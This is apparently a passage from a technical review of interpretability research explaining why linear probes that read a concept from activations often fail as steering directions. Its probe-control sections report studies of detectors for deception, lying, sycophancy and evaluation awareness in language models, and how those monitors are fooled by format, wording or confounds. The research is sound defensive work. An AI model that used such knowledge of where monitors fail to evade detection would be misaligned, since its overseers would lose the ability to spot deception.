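A very small model shows how far presence and effect can diverge. Let *c* be 1 if a name is invented and −1 if it is real, and suppose that the activation at some layer has two coordinates:

$$a = 5c + \text{noise}, \qquad b = 0.5c + \text{noise}$$

The two noise terms are independent and each have a standard deviation of 1. The later layers do not use *a*, but they add *b* to the score of the answer "invented", so raising *b* by 1 raises that score by 1.

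| Direction | AUROC when read | Change in the score per unit push |
|---|---|---|
| *a* alone | almost 1 | 0 |
| *b* alone | 0.76 | 1 |
| Best linear probe | almost 1 | 0.1 |

With noise of this kind, AUROC depends only on the gap between the two groups' averages. The gap is 10 for *a*, so the groups barely overlap, and 1 for *b*, which gives an AUROC of 0.76. The best probe weights each coordinate by its gap. Its unit vector is (0.995, 0.0995), so moving one unit along it raises *b* by only about 0.1.

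The angle between this probe and *b* is 84°. Real models can have a similar gap. In *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, Galeone (2026) found an angle of about 83° between the direction that detects an invented entity and the direction that produces a refusal. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) reports that the best probe was not the best steering direction in 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept.

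The model's answers depend on whether the name is invented, through *b*. A researcher who pushed along *a* and saw no effect might wrongly conclude that there is no such dependence. A failed push is evidence only about the direction tested, and the model may use the same feature along another one.

The best probe's weak effect also depends on the choice of a push of length 1. Adding the entire mean difference, (10, 1), raises *b* by 1, as much as changing a real name to an invented one does. Although the probe's direction is inefficient for steering, ablating it removes the concept's whole influence on the score, because the averages of the two groups differ only along that direction.

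Activation patching combines presence and effect in one number. In *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026), Tanyel and Ayvaz analyse what happens when a researcher copies the component along a direction *v* from one run into another. For small changes, the output changes by about

$$(w \cdot v)\,(v \cdot \Delta)$$

where *w* is the gradient of the output with respect to the activation and Δ is the difference between the activations of the two runs. The first factor is the output's sensitivity to the direction, and the second is how far the runs differ along it, which is what a probe detects. In the two-coordinate model, the average effect of patching is 0 × 10 = 0 for *a* and 1 × 1 = 1 for *b*. For the best probe it is 0.0995 × 10.05, which is also 1.

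The two factors can come from different parts of the network. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) gives an example with three hidden units. One varies with the input but has no effect on the output, and another could affect the output but is normally dormant. Patching along the sum of these two has the same effect as patching the third unit, which the network uses. The first unit supplies the difference between the runs, and the dormant unit supplies the sensitivity.

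### Capacity, responsiveness and alignment

The two-coordinate model has a single output score, but a language model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. In *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment*, Shafran and Geva (2026) derive what a small push does in that case. They measure a concept by the total probability of the tokens that express it, such as "cannot" and "won't" for refusal.

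Let *p<sub>i</sub>* be the probability of token *i*, and let *r<sub>i</sub>* be 1 if the token expresses the concept and 0 otherwise. The model computes a score for each token and then makes each probability proportional to the exponential of the score. If a small push *v* changes the activation, the scores change by approximately *s* = *Jv*, where *J*, the Jacobian, contains the derivative of every score with respect to every entry of the activation. The probabilities must still add up to one, so a token gains only if its score rises by more than the average:

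$$\Delta p_i \approx p_i\,(s_i - \bar{s}), \qquad \bar{s} = \sum_j p_j s_j$$

Adding up these changes over the concept's tokens gives the covariance of *r* and *s*, with each token weighted by its probability. A covariance is always the product of two standard deviations and a correlation, so

$$\text{change in the concept's probability} \approx \underbrace{\sigma_p(Jv)}_{\text{capacity}} \times \underbrace{\sigma_p(r)}_{\text{responsiveness}} \times \underbrace{\mathrm{Corr}_p(r, Jv)}_{\text{alignment}}$$

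Capacity is how unevenly the push changes the scores, and therefore how much it changes the output. Responsiveness depends on how probable the concept's tokens already are. Alignment is how well the tokens whose scores rise match the tokens that express the concept.

Suppose the next word can only be "green", "blue" or "red", with probabilities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3, and the concept is "green". The table gives the rate of change for four pushes.

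| Change in the scores of green, blue, red | Capacity | Responsiveness | Alignment | Change in the probability of "green" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1, 0, 0 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 1.00 | +0.16 |
| +1, +1, 0 | 0.46 | 0.40 | 0.33 | +0.06 |
| 0, +1, 0 | 0.50 | 0.40 | −0.50 | −0.10 |
| +1, +1, +1 | 0 | 0.40 | undefined | 0 |

These rates hold only for small pushes. A tenth of the first push would raise the probability of "green" by about 0.016. The push that favours "blue" has the highest capacity of the four but makes "green" less likely. The last push raises all the scores equally, so it doesn't change any probabilities.

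Since *r* contains only zeros and ones, responsiveness equals the square root of *P*(1 − *P*), where *P* is the concept's total probability. It peaks at 0.5, when *P* is one half. When *P* is 0.001, responsiveness is about 0.03, so a push with the same capacity and alignment has roughly a sixteenth of the effect it has at the peak.

If the two-coordinate model had to choose between "invented" and "real", alignment could only be 1 or −1, and capacity would account for all differences in size between its directions. Capacity is zero along *a* and a tenth as large along the best probe as along *b*.

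Of the three factors, capacity is the closest to binding, although it covers all the steps up to the output. Alignment is more like efficacy because it can be negative, as efficacy is for an inverse agonist. These comparisons are also inferences, and they do not extend to antagonists, which bind but produce no response of their own. A direction with high capacity and no alignment does change the output, but not towards the concept. Responsiveness is a property of the model's state at that moment, much as the response to a drug depends on the condition of the tissue.

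### The three factors in trained models

Shafran and Geva tested the decomposition on 50 concepts in Gemma-2-9B, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen-2.5-7B and Mistral-7B. They had another language model complete 304 sentence openings to express each concept, and also complete each opening neutrally. They assigned a token to a concept if it appeared in that concept's training sentences but in none of the neutral ones. Because there were only a few hundred neutral sentences, some of these tokens probably have little to do with the concept.

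To check capacity, Shafran and Geva pushed activations along random directions at 14 strengths. Capacity closely predicted how much the model's output probabilities changed. It was also concentrated in few directions. They calculated an effective number of dimensions, which would equal 20 if a model were equally sensitive to 20 directions and insensitive to all others. The median was 23.3 for Qwen, 24.8 for Gemma, 30.1 for Mistral and 47.2 for Llama, or about 1% of the activations' dimensions.

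Most directions therefore have little effect on the output, and a probe's direction may be one of them. The probes had 38% more capacity than random directions, while the mean differences had 90% more. This is consistent with probes detecting real activation differences that the later layers hardly use.

Responsiveness also limited what steering could achieve. As long as the text remained fluent, about 94.5% of the increase in probability went to the 2.5% of tokens that were already most likely. Steering along random directions produced the same pattern, which suggests that the limit comes mostly from the context.

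Shafran and Geva showed how capacity and alignment can conflict, using a prompt that states that box A is blue and box B is green and asks for the colour of box A. They pushed along the direction for "green" at different words and measured the probability of "green" as the answer. Capacity was highest at the last word of the prompt, but alignment was only 0.14 there, compared with 0.88 at the word "green". Pushing at "green" had 3.2 times the effect of pushing at the last word, even though "green" came seven tokens earlier.

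The largest experiment used 16,000 passages of web text. Shafran and Geva steered along each concept's mean difference at one of the last eight tokens of a passage and measured the change in the concept's probability at the last token. They then compared cases in the top and bottom quarters of each factor. The effect was 84% smaller when only capacity was low and 95% smaller when only responsiveness was low. Low alignment could reverse the effect, so that steering towards a concept lowered the concept's probability.

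The effect of a small push is by definition the product of the three factors, so a low factor reduces it. The experiment shows that the estimate remains useful for pushes of realistic size, and that a single low factor is a common obstacle. Across the four models, exactly one factor was low in 26% to 31% of the cases, although responsiveness was seldom low where capacity was high.

A further test is more persuasive because it used the factors to choose which tokens to steer. While the model generated text, Shafran and Geva calculated the product of the three factors at every token and steered only the quarter of tokens where it was highest. This worked better than steering the same number of randomly chosen tokens in 19 of 20 combinations of model and layer, by 44% on average. The steering direction stayed the same, so the improvement came entirely from the choice of tokens. Because the factors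 vary with context, a single figure for a direction's capacity or alignment is only an average.

### Probes restricted to sensitive directions

If ordinary probes rely partly on directions that the later layers hardly use, removing those directions from the probes should improve steering. Shafran and Geva tested this with what they call causal probes. For each concept and layer, they averaged the model's sensitivity over the training sentences, selected the 128 directions with the highest capacity, and trained a linear probe that could use only those directions.

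To evaluate the probes, they steered the models at 14 strengths, chose the best strength on some prompts, and tested it on the others. A language model rated how clearly the text expressed the concept and how fluent it was, and the final score combined the two ratings. The median score rose by 118% for Gemma, 57% for Qwen, 23% for Mistral and 17% for Llama. Median detection accuracy fell only slightly, from 93.8% to 90.4%.

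The same restriction applied to the two-coordinate model would remove *a* and leave a probe that reads only *b*. A unit push would then have ten times the effect, but AUROC would fall from almost 1 to 0.76. The much smaller loss in real models suggests that the directions the output is sensitive to contain nearly all the information needed to detect these concepts. Ordinary probes gave weight to other directions that were also informative but had little effect on the output.

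The restricted probes often performed about as well as the mean difference, which is much simpler to compute, so someone who only wants to steer may gain little from training a restricted probe. The probes are mainly useful to researchers who need one direction that both detects a concept and affects the output.

### Lining up with the output

*Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, which reported that steering depends on how well a concept lines up with the output, has a simpler explanation of the same gap between detection and steering. Its measure uses the logit lens. The researcher applies the model's final output matrix to an activation from an earlier layer and counts how often the correct answer gets the highest score. This requires no training. If *C* denotes the step from activation to scores and *d* the steering direction, then approximately

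$$C(h + d) \approx C(h) + C(d)$$

Steering should therefore work when *C*(*d*) gives the target token a high score. In Gemma-2-2B, which has 26 layers, a small trained network recovered the next item from layer 5 with 91% accuracy in sequences such as the days of the week. The logit lens recovered none of these items before layer 18, which is consistent with steering having worked only at late layers.

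The paper also trained linear probes, which were over 93% accurate at every layer, even though steering at early layers had no effect. The probes' accuracy may be weaker evidence than it seems. One of the steering comparisons had 10 prompts with the target answer and 423 without it. If a probe had to separate the same two groups, it could reach 98% accuracy by always choosing the larger one.

On both accounts, a probe's accuracy does not determine whether steering works, and the direction has to raise the scores of the right tokens. For odd and even numbers, for example, the logit lens predicted moderately good steering, but the probability of the target word barely changed. When the paper applied the output matrix to the steering direction, more than 13,000 other tokens scored higher than the target. In Shafran and Geva's terms, this is poor alignment.

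The paper reports a second failure, in which steering towards "she" raised its probability by only 0.012. It attributes this to a starting probability of about 0.4 leaving little room for improvement. But responsiveness at 0.4 is 0.49, almost its maximum, so the decomposition gives no reason to expect a weak effect. The paper's list of results also gives a maximum rise of 0.151 for the same pair of words, one of the largest in the list, so there may not have been a failure to explain.

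Part of the high correlation between the logit-lens measure and steering also comes from concepts for which both were close to zero. When the paper excluded concepts that scored 0.1 or less on the measure, the correlation fell to about 0.5 in Gemma-2-2B and Pythia-2.8B but stayed between 0.84 and 0.93 in the other three models.

Unlike the Jacobian, the logit lens skips the layers between the activation and the output, so it can miss a direction that later layers would convert into the right answer. But it takes much less compute, and for concepts with one-word answers it is a sensible first check before calculating capacity and alignment.

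## Checking what the probe has detected

Like the count in a binding assay, a probe's score needs correcting for background, because several things besides the feature can raise it.

### Scores on new examples

Activations usually have thousands of entries, while a researcher may have only a few hundred labelled examples. A linear probe can then separate the examples perfectly whatever their labels are. Let the rows of a matrix *X* be the activations and let *y* list the labels as +1 or −1. If the rows are linearly independent, which requires at least as many dimensions as examples, the equation

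$$Xw = y$$

has a solution *w* for every possible *y*. For example, the weights (0.6, −0.8) give the activations (3, 1) and (1, 2) readings of 1 and −1, and reversing the signs of the weights swaps the two labels. A perfect score on the training examples is therefore no evidence of a feature.

A probe should be tested only on examples held out of training. These must not be near copies of the training examples, and the researcher should choose the probe's layer without looking at them. If the researcher uses them to pick the best of 30 layers, that layer may beat chance by luck.

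### Random labels

A probe can also score well on held-out text by memorising a label for each word. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured this memorisation for probes that read parts of speech from ELMo, an early language model. They gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag and trained the same kinds of probe to predict it. The tags have nothing to do with grammar, so a probe can learn them only by memorising each word's tag. They defined selectivity as a probe's accuracy on parts of speech minus its accuracy on the random tags.

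| Probe | Accuracy on parts of speech | Accuracy on random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| With one hidden layer | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |

The more complex probe gained 0.1 points on the real task but was far better at memorising, which is a good reason to prefer linear probes. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objected that the random task favours memorisation by design, since each word always has the same tag, whereas in the real task a word such as "love" can be a noun or a verb. Selectivity is still used as a baseline, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability for AI safety, includes it.

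A mean difference isn't trained, but a similar control can be used for it. The researcher randomly flips which member of each pair counts as positive, so that the resulting direction has no meaning. *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (Noël, 2026) applied this control to published measurements of evaluation awareness, a model's ability to tell that it is being tested. The published figure for each model was the largest difference between AUROC and 0.5 at any layer. For one model with seven billion parameters, this figure was 0.19, while the meaningless directions averaged 0.20 or 0.22, depending on the prompt format. Even meaningless directions score well above zero on this measure because it takes the largest difference from many layers.

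### What the words alone reveal

A probe may rely on a real difference between the two groups of text, such as vocabulary. A classifier given only the text can reveal this, but a control with random labels cannot. *From Encoding to Generation* (2026) ran both controls on a probe for ten emotions.

| Method | Held-out accuracy |
|---|---|
| Guessing | 10.0% |
| Probe trained on shuffled labels | 10.6% |
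| Classifier using word statistics | 54.6% |
| Probe on the model's input embeddings | 54.5% |
| Probe on layer 11 | 63.6% |

The layer-11 probe scores more than 50 points above guessing and nine points above a baseline that uses word statistics. The nine-point gain is the better estimate of what the model's layers add.

The margin by which probes beat text-based baselines varies widely between features. In *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026), probes for sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) beat word statistics by only 0.01 to 0.08 in AUROC. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025), a text classifier did significantly worse than the probe.

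The text classifier must also be good enough to find the cue. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) compared its probes with classifiers based on prompt length and special tokens. Noël found that, on the test set the paper used to select those probes, length alone gives an AUROC of 0.595, but word counts give 0.993. A high score on this test set therefore cannot rule out that the probes relied on vocabulary, though Noël's result does not prove that they did.

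An untrained model provides another baseline. Its random weights still turn different words into different vectors, so a probe can often recover information that was already in the words. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) trained probes to tell positive from negative film reviews, using the language model BERT and 100 copies of it with random weights. Probes on every layer of the trained model clearly beat guessing, but none was statistically distinguishable from the probes on the random copies. For parts of speech, only probes on the middle layers were distinguishable from those on the random copies. A probe that fails this comparison gives no evidence that training put the information there, although the information may still be present.

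### Matched pairs and new datasets

Matched pairs differ only in the feature being probed. *False Sense of Security* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) used them to test probes that had detected harmful requests with over 98% accuracy on data like their training data. A language model replaced the harmful content but kept the sentence structure, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". The probes still classified most of these harmless requests as harmful, and their accuracy fell to between 8% and 37%. It recovered to at least 83% when the researchers also rephrased the requests, so the probes had relied heavily on phrasing.

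Even well-matched pairs differ in the words that mark the feature. Noël put the same tasks into 36 combinations of wording, each contrasting a test with ordinary use. Two directions built from the same wording but different tasks were almost identical, with a cosine of 0.9995. Directions built from different wordings had an average cosine of 0.37, an angle of about 68°. A researcher should therefore build the pairs with several wordings and compare the directions.

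The remaining control is to test the probe, unchanged, on a dataset from another source. *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* (2026) tested a deception probe this way on three new datasets and found AUROCs of 0.874, 0.706 and 0.606. Probes trained on the new datasets reached 0.936, 0.950 and 0.869. The activations contained the information in all three cases, but the original direction captured it poorly in two.

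Testing a probe on one new dataset may not be enough to show what it has detected. In *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026), one direction scored 0.931 on a single benchmark, but its median over four benchmarks was 0.485, slightly worse than guessing.

### A probe that detected multiple-choice format

Probes for evaluation awareness usually learn to distinguish benchmark questions from ordinary user requests. Benchmark questions also have a distinctive layout, often with lettered options. In *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, Devbunova (2026) separated a prompt's layout from its purpose by having a language model rewrite user requests as benchmark questions. She used opening lines from a dialogue benchmark as conversational test items. The table gives the share of prompts that probes on layer 24 of Llama-3.1-8B classified as tests.

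| Prompts | Usual training | Training with format balanced |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark questions | 98.8% | 98.5% |
| Conversational test items | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| Ordinary user requests | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| User requests in benchmark format | 94.5% | 7.2% |

The usual probe classified almost entirely by format. Devbunova had matched prompt length between the two training groups, so length could not explain the result. Rewriting the requests in an academic tone without the benchmark layout had practically no effect.

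The balanced probe is less conclusive. Its test prompts came from the same four groups as its training prompts, so it may have learned to recognise the source of each group. An opening line from a dialogue benchmark is also a doubtful example of a test. The study used a single model and does not establish whether that model has some other representation of being tested.

### Truth, role-play and obedience

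Deception probes have similar problems. Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, tested two published probes on openly false text. The probes flagged 87% to 100% of the examples of sarcasm, a game that allows only wrong answers, and actors reciting a scripted lie. They did much better when the model was translating a lie, flagging fewer than 36% of the examples.

von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, reversed correlations that are common in training data. In one of their tests, the model must put the answer to a sum in square brackets. The correct answer has round brackets and a wrong answer has square ones, so a probe that follows obedience instead of truth gives itself away. They ran three such tests on eight earlier probes, and every probe failed at least one.

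A confound can also make a probe score far below chance. Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, trained a model on a game in which it sees a secret bit, 0 or 1, and should report it truthfully to an ally and falsely to a rival. A truth probe trained only on conversations with allies had an AUROC of 0.006 on conversations with rivals. The true bit and the required answer are always the same with allies, so the probe may have learned to detect the required answer instead of the truth. Because the two are opposites with rivals, a probe that follows the required answer ranks the truth backwards there. The low score therefore does not by itself show that the model had learned to hide the truth.

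Probes trained on both kinds of conversation scored 1.000. They also had about twice as many examples, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of separating the two labels. The score does show that the true bit was still readable. However, the bit was given in the prompt, so the probe may have detected only a copy of it.

### Lagged coupling

Xun (2026, *Lagged Coupling*) compared reading and steering over the course of training. The Pythia models suit this because their developers released checkpoints, copies of each model saved during training. Xun used six sizes, from 160 million to 12 billion parameters, and eight checkpoints, from step 1,000 to step 143,000. The four families of tasks included distracting cues and answers that contradict what a model would normally predict. Xun fixed the measurements and decision rules before collecting the main data.

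The study made three measurements for each model and checkpoint:

- how well a linear probe could read the task's target from the activations;
- how well the model's own answer score, the score of the designated answer minus that of its nearest rival, predicted the same target;
- how much steering along the probe's direction, with a push of length one, changed the answer score.

To judge the steering effect, Xun repeated the steering with random directions of the same length at the same place. Xun then calculated a *z*-score, the number of standard deviations between the probe direction's effect and the average effect of the random directions. Xun treated scores between −2 and 2 as no detectable effect.

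The probes had an AUROC of at least 0.990 for every model from step 1,000 onwards on the development data, and at least 0.982 on the final test data. The models' own answers improved much more slowly. Steering had no detectable effect in 43 of the 48 combinations of model and checkpoint, and two of the five exceptions came from the largest model.

| Training step, 12-billion-parameter model | AUROC of the model's own answer score | Steering effect (*z*) |
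|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.524 | −0.12 |
| 2,000 | 0.512 | −2.43 |
| 8,000 | 0.561 | +2.49 |
| 16,000 | 0.662 | −0.31 |
| 143,000 | 0.909 | −0.56 |

Four of the five exceptions were negative, meaning that a push towards the answer lowered the answer's score, and all four came in the first 2,000 steps. The only positive one was gone by the next checkpoint. If all 48 results were independent noise, about two would fall outside the range, so the five exceptions are weak evidence of any effect.

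In the largest model, the typical size of the activations' component along the probe's direction grew 57-fold, from 0.038 to 2.16. The steering effect on the answer score never exceeded 0.016 in any model. Xun concludes that training increasingly strengthens the target's representation in the activations, while later layers make relatively less use of the probe's direction.

The early probe results are hard to interpret because Xun reports no results for an untrained model or a text-only classifier. At step 1,000, the largest model's own answers were barely better than chance. A nearly perfect probe at that stage may be detecting information in the prompt that a random network would also preserve.

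The steering test was also insensitive in the two largest models, where random pushes typically changed the answer score by about 0.03, more than the biggest effect the study found anywhere. Xun reports that stronger pushes had no more effect, which makes it less likely that the dose was too small. But in the largest model, a push of length one was about 26 times the usual component along the direction at step 1,000 and less than half of it at the end of training, so the doses are not comparable across training.

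Xun's claim that models become readable before they become steerable is less well supported than the gap between readability and steerability. It rests partly on 11 combinations of model, checkpoint and task, selected from 192 because their milestones came in the expected order. The planned tests of whether steerability appears at a particular model size or stage of training were inconclusive.

Xun repeated the study on two sizes of OLMo-2, another model family with public checkpoints. The main findings went in the same direction but were weaker. Xun scored the replication as "weak", the highest score possible under the rules with fewer than three sizes.

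The results at the end of training are the most informative. By then the 2.8-billion-parameter model had clearly learned the task (its own answer score had an AUROC of 0.968), and the probe could read the target almost perfectly, but steering along the probe's direction still had no detectable effect. As in the two-coordinate model, the target may affect the answer through another direction.

### What a good score justifies

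A high held-out score that survives these controls justifies using the probe as a detector on text similar to the test data. It also justifies saying that a linear classifier can read information about the feature from the activations that the words alone would not provide. Xun makes the same distinction between using probes as sensors and using them as levers.

The probe's score does not show that the model uses the feature, or that pushing activations along the probe's direction will change the model's behaviour. A low score also does not prove that the feature is absent, as Jayabahu's game demonstrated. Even a probe that passes every control here may have a confound that appears only when the researcher removes the probe's direction from the activations.

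## Choosing the direction to steer along

The probe's own direction is readily available, but it is often a poor one to steer along, even if the probe has passed every control. Fitting a probe finds the direction that best separates two groups of examples, and part of that direction may serve only to cancel noise.

### A probe that cancels noise

In the standard case, the best linear probe depends on two properties of the activations. One is the mean difference, Δμ. The other is the covariance matrix Σ, which records how much each coordinate varies among examples of the same group and which coordinates vary together. If both groups are normally distributed with the same covariance, the direction with the highest possible AUROC is the linear discriminant:

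$$w = \Sigma^{-1}\Delta\mu$$

With enough data, logistic regression, the usual way to train a probe, arrives at the same direction.

Suppose that activations have two coordinates, each with a variance of 1 within a group, and that the correlation between them is 0.9. Real names average (0, 0) and invented names average (1, 0), so Δμ = (1, 0). Then

$$\Sigma = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0.9 \\ 0.9 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \Sigma^{-1}\Delta\mu = \frac{1}{0.19}\begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ -0.9 \end{pmatrix}$$

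The best probe subtracts 0.9 times the second coordinate from the first, even though the two groups do not differ on the second. The second coordinate helps because it indicates how much noise is in the first. A real name with the activation (1.2, 1.3) looks invented from its first coordinate alone. But its second coordinate is high too, so both are probably high for a reason unrelated to the feature. The probe's reading is 1.2 − 0.9 × 1.3 = 0.03, close to the average for real names.

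| Direction | Gap between the groups' averages | Standard deviation within a group | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| First coordinate, (1, 0) | 1 | 1 | 0.76 |
| Second coordinate, (0, 1) | 0 | 1 | 0.50 |
| Best probe, (1, −0.9) | 1 | 0.44 | 0.95 |

The gap is the same for the probe as for the first coordinate alone, so the whole improvement comes from the smaller spread. For steering, however, the second coordinate is a drawback. A push of length one along the probe's direction raises the first coordinate by 0.74 and lowers the second by 0.67. Replacing a real name with an invented one does not cause this drop in the second coordinate. If later layers use the second coordinate for something else, the push will disturb that too.

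The two-coordinate model in the section on binding had independent noise, so its best probe and its mean difference pointed the same way. The probe steered weakly because later layers did not use one of the coordinates. Correlated noise is a separate cause of what Wattenberg and Viégas called the predict/control discrepancy, and a model can have both causes.

Which direction steers better depends on what the later layers read, not on covariance alone. If they read only the first coordinate, a unit push along the mean difference changes their reading by 1 and a unit push along the probe changes it by 0.74. If they read the same combination as the probe, a unit push along the mean difference still changes the reading by 1, but one along the probe changes it by 1.35. A researcher can steer with the mean difference without knowing which linear reading the model uses, because adding all of it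 changes any such reading by exactly the average difference between the two groups. However, the mean difference also includes any confound that separates the groups.

### Filters and patterns

Neuroscientists ran into this problem when they began training classifiers on brain recordings. In *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* (2013), Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues distinguished a filter, the weights that extract a signal from the measurements, from a pattern, which describes how strongly the signal appears in each measurement. In their simplest example, one electrode records a signal of interest plus the heartbeat, and another records only the heartbeat. The best filter is (1, −1), because subtracting the second recording removes the heartbeat. The pattern is (1, 0), because only the first electrode records the signal. A surgeon who used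 the filter to locate the signal might therefore cut in the wrong place.

An uninformative measurement can even have the larger weight. In another of their examples, the best filter is (1, 2), although only the first measurement differs between the conditions. Using both measurements instead of the first alone raises the correlation with the condition from 0.83 to 0.92.

To convert a filter *w* into a pattern *a*, a researcher multiplies it by the covariance of all the data, with both groups pooled:

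$$a \propto \Sigma_x w$$

If half the names in the earlier example are invented, pooling raises the variance of the first coordinate from 1 to 1.25 and leaves the other entries of the matrix unchanged. Multiplying by the probe's weights gives

$$\begin{pmatrix} 1.25 & 0.9 \\ 0.9 & 1 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ -0.9 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 0.44 \\ 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

which points along the mean difference. This is true in general: the pattern of the linear discriminant is the mean difference. *Navigating Neural Space* (2022) applied the distinction to artificial neural networks and likewise found that fitting a pattern to a label with two values gives the difference between the group averages.

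A pattern describes how activations differ when the feature is present, but finding it does not involve changing anything in the model. In *The Geometry of Truth* (2023), Marks and Tegmark supplied evidence from interventions. They considered a model that represents truth and another feature along directions that are not at right angles. If the training statements vary in the other feature, the direction found by logistic regression may tilt away from that feature's direction, so that the variation does not affect the probe's output. They therefore used the mean difference as a probe. It was about as accurate as probes trained in other ways, including on new datasets, and intervening along it had more effect on the model's outputs.

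### Directions between the two

The tilt is sometimes small. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) compared the mean difference with logistic regression for two concepts in a Llama and a Qwen model. For compassion, the average angle between the two directions was about 8° in Llama and 11° in Qwen. For honesty, it was about 20° in Llama and 37° in Qwen, where the honest and dishonest examples overlapped more.

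The fitting method matters as well. Researchers commonly penalise large weights to stop a probe from fitting accidents of the training data. In the formula for the discriminant, the corresponding change is to add a constant λ to every variance:

$$w_\lambda \propto (\Sigma + \lambda I)^{-1}\Delta\mu$$

Here *I* is the identity matrix. Increasing λ reduces the influence of the correlations and moves the direction towards the mean difference. In the example with a correlation of 0.9, the directions are as follows.

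| λ | Direction | Angle from the mean difference | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, −0.9) | 42° | 0.95 |
| 1 | (1, −0.45) | 24° | 0.87 |
| 10 | (1, −0.08) | 5° | 0.78 |
| No limit | (1, 0) | 0° | 0.76 |

*Pretty Linear Liars* (2026) reports that such a penalty brought probes much closer to a benchmark direction obtained by optimising interventions on the model. A probe fitted without a penalty was nearly perpendicular to that direction, at an angle of 85° to 90°. With a penalty chosen by how well the resulting direction worked in interventions, the angle fell to between 26° and 29°. These probes predicted continuous quantities, and the paper's theory does not cover logistic regression.

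In *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, Sadeghi and Becker measured reading and steering for 14 directions spanning the family, from a very small λ to the mean difference, in Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B. For truthfulness, they tested how well the probe separated true from false answers to questions, and measured the steering effect as the rise in the true answer's log-likelihood relative to that of the best false one. For sentiment, they tested the probe on restaurant and shop reviews, and measured the steering effect as the shift from negative to positive words in the model's continuation.

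A direction could seem to steer well simply because it disturbs the model more. To control for this, Sadeghi and Becker compared the directions' effects at strengths that changed the model's next-token predictions by the same small amount on 200 neutral sentences from Wikipedia. They measured this change using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the predictions stay the same.

In the main experiment, the best probes had a λ close to the average variance within a group and an AUROC of 0.96 to 0.98. Using the mean difference as the probe gave an AUROC of only 0.60 to 0.89. The best steering directions had a λ between 10 and 316 times the average variance, which put them much closer to the mean difference than the best probes were.

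Sadeghi and Becker repeated the measurements at ten layers of each model for both concepts. In 59 of the 60 combinations, the best steering directions lay closer to the mean difference than the best probes did. The exception was truthfulness at layer 4 of Llama, where the mean difference hardly steered the model. In four of the 59, the ranges of best directions overlapped within statistical error.

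### What was less stable

The loss of effect from steering along a probe varied much more than the separation itself. In the main experiment, the probes used slightly different texts from the steering prompts. The sentiment probe, for example, used up to 120 words of a review, while the steering prompt had only the first 24 words and an unfinished closing sentence. Sadeghi and Becker therefore ran a control in which the texts matched. The table gives the steering effect of a direction near the best probe, with λ equal to the average variance, as a share of the mean difference's effect.

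| Concept | Model | Original texts | Matched texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truthfulness | Llama | 21% | 29% |
| Truthfulness | Qwen | 25% | 19% |
| Truthfulness | Gemma | 64% | 130% |
| Sentiment | Llama | 76% | 22% |
| Sentiment | Qwen | 79% | 34% |
| Sentiment | Gemma | 100% | 54% |

For truthfulness in Gemma, matching the texts made this direction better than the mean difference, mainly because the mean difference lost two thirds of its effect when the prompt no longer contained an instruction to answer carefully. Even there, the best steering directions had a larger λ than the best probes.

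It was equally unclear whether an intermediate direction has more effect than the mean difference. For sentiment with the original texts, the best intermediate direction had 27% to 56% more effect, even on examples not used to choose it. With matched texts, the advantage disappeared in Llama and Gemma and shrank to 31% in Qwen. For truthfulness, intermediate directions had a clear advantage at some layers but not at the main one. The advantage also appeared in Llama and Qwen when the researchers rotated activations towards a direction instead of adding it, although their version of rotation favoured the intermediate directions.

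A simple calculation explains most of the pattern, assuming that only the part of a push along the mean difference affects behaviour. Near the best probe, the cosine with the mean difference was 0.25 to 0.46, so more than half of each push would have had no effect. Holding the side effect fixed allowed a push only 1.3 to 1.5 times as strong, which was too little to compensate. The calculation correctly predicted the range of λ in which steering worked best for all six combinations of model and concept. It underestimated the effects in Gemma, whose mean difference includes a large component that is useful for neither reading nor steering.

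The mean difference is therefore the sensible first choice, and it should come from the same kind of prompt and the same token position as the planned steering. A researcher who can do more runs can also try a few intermediate directions, as long as separate prompts are used to choose between them and to test the chosen one. The comparison is limited because Sadeghi and Becker measured shifts in likelihood, which do not necessarily change the model's answer, and used the formula above instead of probes trained in the usual way.

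Probes and steering directions also have to be converted differently when a researcher moves them to another model. If a matrix *M* converts model A's activations into model B's, a steering direction *v* becomes *Mv*, because it is a change in the activations. A probe has to give the same reading in model B, so the researcher multiplies it by the transpose of the matrix that converts B's activations into A's. Sadeghi and Becker found that transferred probes kept 81% to 91% of the above-chance performance of the second model's own probe. Transferred mean differences kept 44% to 93% of the steering effect. Part of that loss may have occurred because the conversion matrices fitted the test material less well than neutral text.

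### Output format and invented entities

For some behaviours, the same direction both detects and drives the behaviour. When asked for JSON, a standard data format, Gemma-2-2B always puts the answer inside a block marked by three backticks. Galeone and colleagues took the vector in the model's output matrix that favours an opening brace and subtracted the vector that favours the backticks. Reading activations along the resulting direction separates the two formats. Adding it in layers 20 to 25 removed the backticks from every answer and kept the answers correct. None of 100 random directions changed the format.

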